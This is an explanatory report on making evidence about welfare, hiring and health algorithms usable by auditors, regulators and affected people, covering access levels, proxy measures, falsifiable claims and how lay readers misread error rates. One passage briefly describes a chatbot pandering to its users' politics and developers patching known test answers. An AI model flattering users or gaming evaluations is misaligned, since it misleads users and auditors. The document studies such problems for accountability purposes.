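# Making technical evidence about AI systems usable by auditors, regulators and the people affected

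## Who has to judge an AI system, and what they need to know

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, screen job applicants and predict which patients will need hospital care. The engineers who build such a system can test it, look inside it and read the records of how they made it. Auditors, regulators and the people affected by its decisions mostly cannot, and many would struggle to understand the results even if they had access. Translation means putting technical evidence into a form that a non-expert can use to reach a correct judgment. That judgment is usually about the intended outcome, which is what an organisation introduced the system to achieve for people, rather than the system's test score.

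The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models. More disclosure would only partly solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes expert judgment.

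### Three readers and their decisions

An auditor is someone outside the development team who checks a system, or a developer's claims about it, against stated criteria. Some auditors work elsewhere in the same organisation, and some are outside firms that it hires. Others, such as journalists and charities, have no contract with it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). The auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports a finding. For example, from 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a short set of rules to help choose which student grants to verify, based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Using data and documentation from the agency, outside auditors found that the rules discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can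 AI be Auditable?*, report that the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

A regulator has to decide whether to leave a company alone, order changes, impose a fine or open an investigation. It faces that choice for many companies at once, so it first needs a way to tell which ones deserve attention. New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces a law requiring employers who use automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged that enforcement "ineffective", in part because the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a summary reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller also said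 the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their AI use or post their audits. Without those disclosures, a regulator has no technical evidence to interpret.

People affected by an AI system's decisions or behaviour, whether or not they use it, have to decide whether to accept an outcome or contest it. For example, someone who has just claimed Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills until the first regular payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to select the riskiest requests for an official to approve or decline. A claimant whose request goes to that official needs to know which facts counted against her and how to correct a mistake. She also needs to know that a model was involved. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Caroline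 Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who argues that people need this information "in order to be able to exercise your rights".

### Models, training and errors

The DWP tool is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. It uses a model, a computer program that turns an input (here, an advance request) into an output (an assessment of risk). DWP calls the model a "supervised machine learning classifier" in its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A classifier sorts cases into categories. "Machine learning" means that the developers derived the sorting rules from data instead of writing them by hand, and "supervised" means that the data were past cases with the right answers attached.

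During training, a program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The largest models train on billions or trillions of examples. In a neural network, the design behind today's chatbots, the most important of these numbers are the weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations, the values the units compute as they process an input, change with every request. Together, weights and activations make up the model internals. A developer can print them all, but a large model has billions of weights, and none of them is labeled.

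A model is also only one part of a system, which includes the software around it and, in practice, the official who makes the final decision. Claimants deal with the whole system, so they can be harmed even when the model is good if the official reviews its output carelessly. Careful review can also catch a poor model's mistakes.

To find out whether training worked, developers run the finished model on a test set, which is a group of cases they held back from training. They do this for much the same reason that a teacher keeps last week's worked examples out of the exam. A benchmark is a standardised test that many developers run, so that people can compare models. If benchmark questions slip into the training data, which researchers call data contamination, the scores come out too high. Scores can mislead even without contamination. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in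 which results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 738* describes another DWP algorithm that succeeded in a pilot but then wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims as high risk. About two-thirds of the claims it flagged were legitimate, which implies that it flagged some 300,000 in all.

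Each of those 200,000 was a false positive, a case wrongly flagged. A false negative is a case wrongly missed, here a fraudulent claim that went through. If the department lowers the level of risk at which it refers a claim, it catches more fraud but also wrongly flags more honest claimants. Raising the level has the opposite effect. False negatives are usually harder to count, because few people investigate a claim that wasn't flagged.

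The number of rejected requests isn't enough to judge the advances model. Trendall reports that over three years officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment*. The 7,000 rejections don't show how much fraud the model missed or how many honest claimants it flagged. Officials also knew that the model had flagged these requests when they rejected them, and people tend to defer to automated output (researchers call this automation bias). The number of rejections is therefore only a proxy, or indirect measure, of the fraud the model caught.

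### What an outsider can see

An outsider's access determines how much of this they can check. Someone with black-box access can only give the system inputs and see its outputs, as most people do with ChatGPT. Someone with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals.

Auditors can learn a lot from black-box access, which lets them submit inputs to a system and observe its outputs. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis services on a deliberately diverse set of faces. IBM's service got the gender of dark-skinned women wrong about 35% of the time, against 1% for light-skinned men, as Verma and colleagues recount, and IBM and Microsoft later improved their products. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The auditor is undeniably observing the system's own behaviour, the company does not have to open up its code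 or data, and the same test still works after the developer has rebuilt the model.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in effect that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. A developer who knows the test questions can also patch those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Their example is a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only hold many conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's activations for any trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal. If a separate classifier found none, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not pander in this way, though how strong would depend on how good the classifier is.

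The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur describe the minimum access an auditor needs, and they accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. How much more access an auditor needs probably depends on the range of requests the system handles. The advances model handles one kind of request, while a chatbot accepts any text.

Access matters because people need different knowledge to answer different questions about an AI system. The three kinds of knowledge are evidence of performance, the model's internals, and records of how people built and used the system.

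Performance evidence consists of test results and records of use that show how often a system succeeds and fails, and for whom. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with what defendants went on to do. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS disputed the charge of bias. ProPublica did its analysis without the tool's formula, which the company keeps secret. But a defendant can't learn from an error rate why her own score is high.

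Model internals are evidence about how a system reaches its outputs, what information it relies on, and whether it might behave differently in untested situations, but not about whether its results are any good. The DUO rules, for example, had no hidden workings. They used three simple factors, none of which mentioned migration, and only data about the students exposed the discrimination.

Records of how people built and used a system include the training data, the code, the developer's own test results and the details of deployment. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can use the records to trace a fault to its source, find out whether the developer knew about it, and see whether anyone is using the system for a task it was never tested on. The records also help the auditor decide what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group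 of people produced the training data, the auditor has a fair idea which biases to test for. But the records cannot establish how the system behaves, since a team can document its work well and still release a system that fails.

An auditor may want all three kinds of evidence. A regulator can often act on performance evidence and records. The affected person is harder to serve, because she usually wants to know about one decision, and general evidence about a system seldom settles whether that decision was right.

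### Publishing, explaining and letting someone check

People often confuse three ways of being open about a system. Publishing information means putting it where others can find it. Explaining it means stating it in terms they can follow. Making it checkable means giving them, or someone they trust, a way to find out whether it is true.

DWP has done much of the first two. After years of campaigning by outside groups, it published the record for the advances model, which opens with a plain account of what an advance is and what the model does. It also withheld detail from 17 fields, including the quantity of data, how the department collects it and with whom it shares it, because it says the details could help fraudsters. That is a serious reason, but without those details someone could understand the whole record and still be unable to confirm it. People can't test the reason either, because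 Selman told Trendall that they can challenge a refusal under freedom of information law but have no such route here.

Brazil's space-research agency, INPE, went much further with its forest monitoring. It made both the code and the output public, and journalists, campaigners and prosecutors now match its alerts against raids on illegal loggers and check the government's enforcement figures, as Verma and colleagues describe. Few of them probably needed to read the code. Where this much openness would be dangerous, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to everyone else.

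A translation works if its readers can tell a system that meets its purpose from one that does not. This is a stricter standard than whether readers feel informed or trust the system more. Suppose one welfare model finds fraud while honest people get their money on time, another does neither, and readers see a summary of each in the same style. If 80% of readers approve of the good model and 80% approve of the bad one, the summaries have reassured readers without helping them tell the models apart. If the figures are 80% and 30%, the 50-point gap is a reasonable measure of how well readers can tell them apart. The gap is zero if readers trust every system or suspect every system.

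Cen and Alur similarly treat the audit itself as a statistical test. It starts from a presumption, such as that the company complies with the law, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. The auditor's choice of threshold then determines how often the audit fails a sound system or passes a faulty one.

Official statements can be true and still fail this standard. A DWP spokesperson described the advances model as "three times better at identifying fraud risk", a phrase that gives no baseline. Three times a very low rate is still a low rate, so the description could fit a useful tool or a nearly useless one. The department's most senior official was more helpful when he gave Parliament the figure of under £5 million over three years and said that other controls had prevented considerably more fraud.

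### Building a system that others can check

A summary cannot meet the standard if the evidence behind it does not exist. Verma and colleagues define auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. This depends on whether an outsider can obtain and trace the data, the decisions and the processes behind them. They distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether humans can understand how it works. An outsider can audit an opaque model if good logs let them measure what it did, but may be unable to audit even an easily understood model if nobody kept a record of its decisions.

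Most of this has to be in place before the system starts work, because decisions can't be logged retroactively. Verma and colleagues found that developers often regard such documentation as time-consuming and optional. In 2019, for example, Buenos Aires connected its street cameras to a face-recognition system for finding fugitives, but did not keep adequate logs or accuracy records. Only a lawsuit revealed that police had improperly run searches on nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and that at least 140 wrongful stops or arrests had followed. A court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.

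Someone also has to decide early which facts about people to keep, and affected people can help. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops in which 17 participants without AI expertise readily named possible harms, though they needed support to choose measures. DWP has been able to test the advances model fully for only one of the characteristics that British equality law protects, age. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the design of the data systems prevented tests for race or gender, and that the department may have created systems "untestable for discrimination". But to test for racial bias, the department would have to hold or link data about race, which some claimants would rather not hand over. With the age data, the department could see that the model was more likely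 to flag claimants aged 35 and over, and that those flags were less likely to be correct.

DWP plans to retrain the model, after which its published fairness findings will describe a version it no longer runs. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds. A claimant who disputes an old decision can tell which findings apply to it only if the department recorded which version flagged her.

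## Turning an intended outcome into a claim that outsiders can check

Nobody can judge whether a system achieves its intended outcome until someone has written down what result would show that it doesn't. "The tool will make checks fairer" is too vague, because the tool's supporters could read almost any result as a success. It is best to write the claim before the results come in, when nobody knows which number will make the system look good.

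To write such a claim, the organisation states the purpose in ordinary words, names who should benefit and who could be harmed, chooses a measure, decides what to compare the results with, sets a threshold, and says what result would count as failure.

### A worked example

Imagine a city that receives 10,000 new claims for housing benefit a year. Staff hold back 1,000 to check, which delays payment by about three weeks. The checks find a mistake that matters in 400 cases, so the other 600 people wait needlessly. The city now wants a model to choose which claims to check.

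The purpose should be stated in words a claimant would use. "Paying people the right amount on time, so that nobody has to pay money back later" is more useful than "detecting irregularities" because it describes what the tool is for, not just what it does, and suggests what to count.

People who made an honest mistake benefit if the city catches the mistake before it becomes a debt, but people with correct claims lose if the tool delays those claims, especially if they have no savings. The city should also list the groups it has reason to worry about, such as parents and people without citizenship, since it probably won't test for harm to a group it hasn't listed.

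The city counts the correct claims it delays and the people it overpays. The number of claims flagged and the money saved would be easy to measure, but neither shows how many people waited unnecessarily. To count overpayments, the city has to look at claims that nobody flagged, which it can do at the review every claimant has after six months. The officials who decide whether a claim was correct shouldn't know whether staff or the tool picked it.

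The usual comparison is with the process that the tool would replace. Last year's figures are a start, but rules and applicants change, so for one year the city randomly assigns each claim to one of two halves. Staff choose which claims to check in one half, and the tool chooses in the other.

The city has to set the threshold by judgment, because no formula gives the right one. Staff delay 60 correct claims per 1,000, and the city decides that only a fall to 40 would justify the cost and risk of a new system. It also sets a limit of 50 per 1,000 for each group. In a group with only 200 claims, a tool that delayed 40 per 1,000 on average would still exceed that limit by chance roughly one time in six. The city therefore applies the limit only to groups with at least 1,000 claims in the tool's half, where the chance is about one in twenty or less.

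Finally, the city decides that breaking any limit will end the tool's use, and it publishes three claims:

1. If your claim is correct, the tool is less likely than our staff to delay your payment. Last year staff delayed 60 correct claims in every 1,000. The tool must delay no more than 40, and fewer than staff delay during the trial.
2. The tool will not leave more people owing us money. Last year we overpaid 20 people in every 1,000. With the tool, it must be no more than 20, and no more than in the half that staff handle.
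3. The tool will not load the delays onto one group. Among women, men, parents and people without citizenship, it must delay no more than 50 correct claims in every 1,000.

A claimant can disagree with these. The third, for example, would allow the tool to delay 30 men and 50 women per 1,000. The city chose a limit because it is easy to understand and keeps every group below last year's average, but someone could reasonably demand equal rates instead, and the stated limit lets them see what they are disputing.

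### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took many of these steps with Smart Check, a system it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications should go to investigators. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw documented the project together. MIT Technology Review's account is also available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

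Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of them. It also wanted to avoid bias and outperform its own caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the purpose was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

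These were fairly good claims, but the public version was weaker. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's online Algorithm Register, the city described the model as better than staff at picking applications to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics, but gave no figures for either claim. The city said it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents, but didn't say what result would settle that. It last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but still presents both advantages and leaves out the pilot's results.

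Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that all groups should bear equally. It rejected another measure, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, because it thought this was mostly about efficiency.

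The choice of measure determined which group the first model was judged to be biased against. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7% of Dutch ones, so the city's measure showed bias against non-Dutch applicants. The rejected measure, which counts errors only among the people flagged, showed bias against Dutch applicants, because the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch people it flagged, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch.

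The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had made real mistakes, for example, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. The gap in wrongful flags between the two nationality groups nearly vanished, though Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the rejected measure grew substantially. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

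The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The journalists found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city had never tested for.

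The city seems to have set the cut-off score too low for real applicants, which would explain part of the failure. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have prevented the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of it. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap of about 22%. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time. The real counts may have been different, but a pilot of this size probably could not have shown convincingly whether the model was fair.

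The accounts disagree about the comparison. MIT Technology Review reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, since it describes staff checking labels the model had already assigned. If that account is right, the city stopped comparing the model with its caseworkers when the results began to affect real people.

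In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

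Stopping was defensible, but the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". A failure rule should also cover what happens to the old process, especially if the trial has exposed its faults.

Outsiders know this much because Amsterdam was unusually open. The city gave reporters its models and documentation, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, returning only totals. The reporters had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

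### When the measure is not the outcome

Smart Check was trained on officials' past judgments about which applications were worth investigating, which the city admitted were subjective. Like DWP's count of rejected advance requests, these judgments were only a proxy for the intended outcome, and a model can predict a proxy very well and still fail the people it should help.

The best-known example is an American algorithm that hospitals use to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more to treat and insurers already record costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539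 white patients at a large academic hospital.

The score was fair as a prediction of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that include poverty, distrust and discrimination, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

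The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients themselves, but this corrected only a small part of the bias.

An auditor asked to check the claim "the score predicts costs equally well for Black and white patients" would have confirmed it, and the developer could have shown that the model never used race. Finding the problem required checking whether the sickest patients got help.

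Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
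| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding expensive and ill patients, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

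Even the number of chronic conditions is only a proxy, though a closer one, because the programme exists to help people and the sickest patients may not be those it can help most. If a measure could improve while the intended beneficiaries became worse off, the written claim needs a second measure that would expose this. This is why the invented city counts both delays and debts.

Sometimes no existing record contains the outcome, and someone has to watch people use the system. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a research forum called FRAME to do this on a large scale. Thousands of volunteers would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI products and report where they corrected the output, worked around it or gave up. A script would run the same tasks on the same products without human users, and the difference would show how much of a system's apparent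 value remains when people use it. The forum would then turn the results into indicators of outcomes such as rework, accessibility and harm.

A benchmark can show whether a chatbot solves algebra problems, but an employer wants to know whether it saves staff time or creates extra work. Schwartz and Waters also object to figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of answers in which a model makes something up), because a reader can't tell which answers were counted or which users the figure applies to. FRAME would help most with general-purpose products and less with welfare tools, because volunteers working through a scenario don't face the real consequences of a late payment, such as missing their rent.

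### Who chooses the measure

Developers have a good case for choosing the measure themselves, because they know which data exist, how reliable those data are and which measures conflict. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions, where lay participants wanted to use income or employment data that the system doesn't hold.

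The people affected may object to the aim itself, and then no choice of measure will satisfy them. In autumn 2021 Amsterdam presented Smart Check, an algorithm for screening benefit applications for fraud, to its Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled. The council's comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. The city went ahead. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, on the city's research website, Open Research Amsterdam, credits the council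 with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that the council wanted the project to stop.

The council's objection was about purpose and was reasonable, though De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and doubted it would ever have agreed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. That tool would use similar data and could face similar tests for bias, but would serve a different aim. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

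Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, disagrees and asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. The question is fair, because refusing a tool leaves the existing process in place. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered that process discriminatory, but she could want better caseworkers and no algorithm without contradicting herself.

The law doesn't specify which fairness measure to use. According to TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), lawyers and data scientists often find it unclear how far the numerical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A court could therefore find a tool discriminatory even if it meets its published fairness threshold.

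The most sensible division of labour probably follows the order of the six steps. Elected representatives should decide the purpose and who should bear the harm, after hearing from the people affected, because technical knowledge gives developers no special authority over those questions. Developers can then set out the possible measures and explain what each would miss. *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), a report by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, similarly urges municipalities to ask whether they need an algorithm before they introduce one, and to publish their impact assessments.

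Amsterdam did this late. It consulted the Participation Council two years after design work began, and told its elected city council about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. By then the city had a trained model, a fairness measure and a pilot plan, so outsiders could only decide whether to object.

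## Presenting error rates and test scores so that non-experts read them correctly

Even a well-chosen measure fails if people misread it, and error rates are easy to misread. A benefits tool that, like Amsterdam's, picks out claims for investigation might screen 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrongful, meaning that the claimant isn't entitled to the money. It might flag 160 of the wrongful claims and 980 honest ones.

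Engineers usually present such results in a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's predictions with the truth. Its four cells have technical names. True positives are the wrongful claims that the tool flagged, and true negatives are the honest claims that it left alone. False positives and false negatives are its two kinds of mistake. The table is easier to follow when it simply counts people:

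| | Wrongful claim | Honest claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool was right about 8,980 claims (160 plus 8,820), so it is 89.8% accurate. But a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, because it would be right about all 9,800 honest claims, even though it would never catch a wrongful one. When wrongful claims are rare, accuracy mostly measures how often a tool is right about honest claims.

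A claimant whom the tool has flagged wants to know how often its flags are right. Of the 1,140 people it flagged, 160 had made wrongful claims, or about 14%. The other 980, or 86%, had done nothing wrong. Yet the department could truthfully say that the tool flags only 10% of honest claimants, and many readers would take this to mean that a flagged claim is 90% likely to be wrongful. Both percentages describe the same 980 people, who make up 10% of the 9,800 honest claimants and 86% of the 1,140 people flagged.

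Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because the reader has ignored the base rate, which is how common wrongful claims were to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of wrongful claims that the tool catches and *f* is the share of honest claims that it flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.02, *c* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, so 0.016 / 0.114, or 14%, of the tool's flags are correct. If 20% of claims were wrongful, 67% of its flags would be correct. If the developers tested it on equal numbers of wrongful and honest claims, as they may be tempted to do when wrongful claims are scarce, the share would be 89%. When the tool went live, that share would drop to 14%, even though its error rates had not changed.

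A press officer could truthfully report that this tool catches 80% of wrongful claims, or that it is seven times better than picking claims at random (14% against 2%), while a critic could say just as truthfully that it is wrong about six of every seven people it flags. Whether the tool is worth having depends on what happens to the 980 people it wrongly flags. That number may be tolerable if an official glances at each file and pays on time, but probably isn't if each person waits three weeks for rent money. Publishing the four counts at least lets readers work out all of these figures, whichever one the publisher put in the headline.

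### What helps people read the table

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested whether lay people can read a confusion matrix, using ProPublica's Florida data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They interviewed seven people from non-technical university courses, then surveyed 102 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks.

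All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey respondents had trouble with the table's terms. One interviewee, who knew the word "positive" from medical tests, couldn't tell whether it meant "high risk" or "reoffended". In the survey, 54% were unsure which way to read the table, and 45% had trouble with its layers. One interviewee, when asked how many people the tool had labelled high risk who also reoffended, added up everyone with a high-risk label. Only about 10% of the survey respondents wanted help comparing quantities.

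The researchers then designed four replacements. One was the same matrix with everyday labels, such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended". The other three showed the same numbers and everyday labels as a bar chart, a tree diagram and a flow chart with arrows from the tool's label to what the defendant later did.

In the main experiment, 483 people each saw one version and answered 11 questions. Four questions asked them to find a number, such as how many of the defendants the tool had labelled high risk did not reoffend. Four asked them to compare two groups or work out a percentage. Three asked them to predict, for example, in which group a new defendant who won't reoffend is more likely to be labelled high risk.

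| Version | Correct answers out of 11 | "Easy to understand", out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Matrix with everyday labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Everyday labels produced most of the improvement, and they require no extra resources. The further gain from the flow chart is less certain. If the chart made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 3% of the time, and the researchers tried three charts, which made a chance result more likely. Readers also didn't feel that the flow chart was any easier, perhaps because it was unfamiliar, so a publisher who only asked people which version was clearest would have had no reason to choose it.

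The labels helped people find numbers much more than they helped people reason with them. Scores on the four number-finding questions rose from 2.8 to 3.6. Scores on the four comparison questions rose from 2.6 to 2.9, which could be due to chance. The comparison questions included the two percentages that cause trouble with the benefits tool: the share of innocent people whom it flags, and the share of flagged people who are innocent. Readers with a clearly labelled table still got more than a quarter of the comparison questions wrong, so the publisher should do the division for them and print the answer in a sentence.

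The participants were American online workers, mostly aged 25 to 44, who earned a bonus for correct answers about a single subject. Shen and colleagues asked for replications in other kinds of decision. The finding about labels is large enough that it very likely carries over to decisions about benefits, but the ranking of the charts might well change.

### From reading a figure to acting on it

People can know how often a model errs and still follow its bad advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify images of tissue as healthy or diseased, according to whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was wrong about ten, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct,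 and a third read nothing about accuracy.

On the ten images that the AI got wrong, students told "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. The experiment shows that students told "20% wrong" did better than those told nothing. It is only weak evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", because the gap between those two groups could easily be chance. The paper's summary nevertheless presents the results as clear support for stating the risk of error.

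The students who had read nothing about accuracy copied the AI's mistakes more than anyone else did, although they had noticed them. They also gave the most accurate estimate of its error rate afterwards, 22%, when the true figure was 17%.

In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, with no figure, had a similar effect. Those who read it made errors on about 17% of the images that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. But anyone could check these images by eye, whereas an official looking at a flagged claim often can't see whether the flag is right. A warning then gives her a reason to doubt the flag but no way to check it.

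He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used a task that people could not check so easily. In their main study, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loans, first alone and then with a model's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second group also read that the model was 75% accurate. A third group read the accuracy figure and was also told that the model was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine.

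Neither the accuracy figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the model. Participants' final decisions were right 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the accuracy figure and 48% with a comparison. Always following the model would have been right more often than any of these averages. People who knew the subject of the comparison well found it more useful and felt that they understood the system better, but the researchers did not test whether they did. One participant objected to the comparison with weather forecasts because they thought forecasts were wrong most of the time.

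He and colleagues suspect that participants overrated their own judgment. In a pilot without any advice, people got only 43% of the loans right. If participants did overrate themselves, explaining the model's 75% accuracy more clearly would not have helped much, because they didn't know how accurate they were themselves. This is another reason to print a model's error rate beside that of the people it would assist or replace.

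Information about the individual case seems more useful than an overall figure. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 Americans to guess whether various people earned more than $80,000. Most had help from a model that was wrong in 8 of 40 cases. Any information about the model's performance improved the guesses. Participants were better at telling when to trust the model if they saw its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people, and the latter seemed to help slightly more. Confidence scores can still mislead, because a model can be highly confident in a wrong prediction, and the study deliberately included such mistakes.

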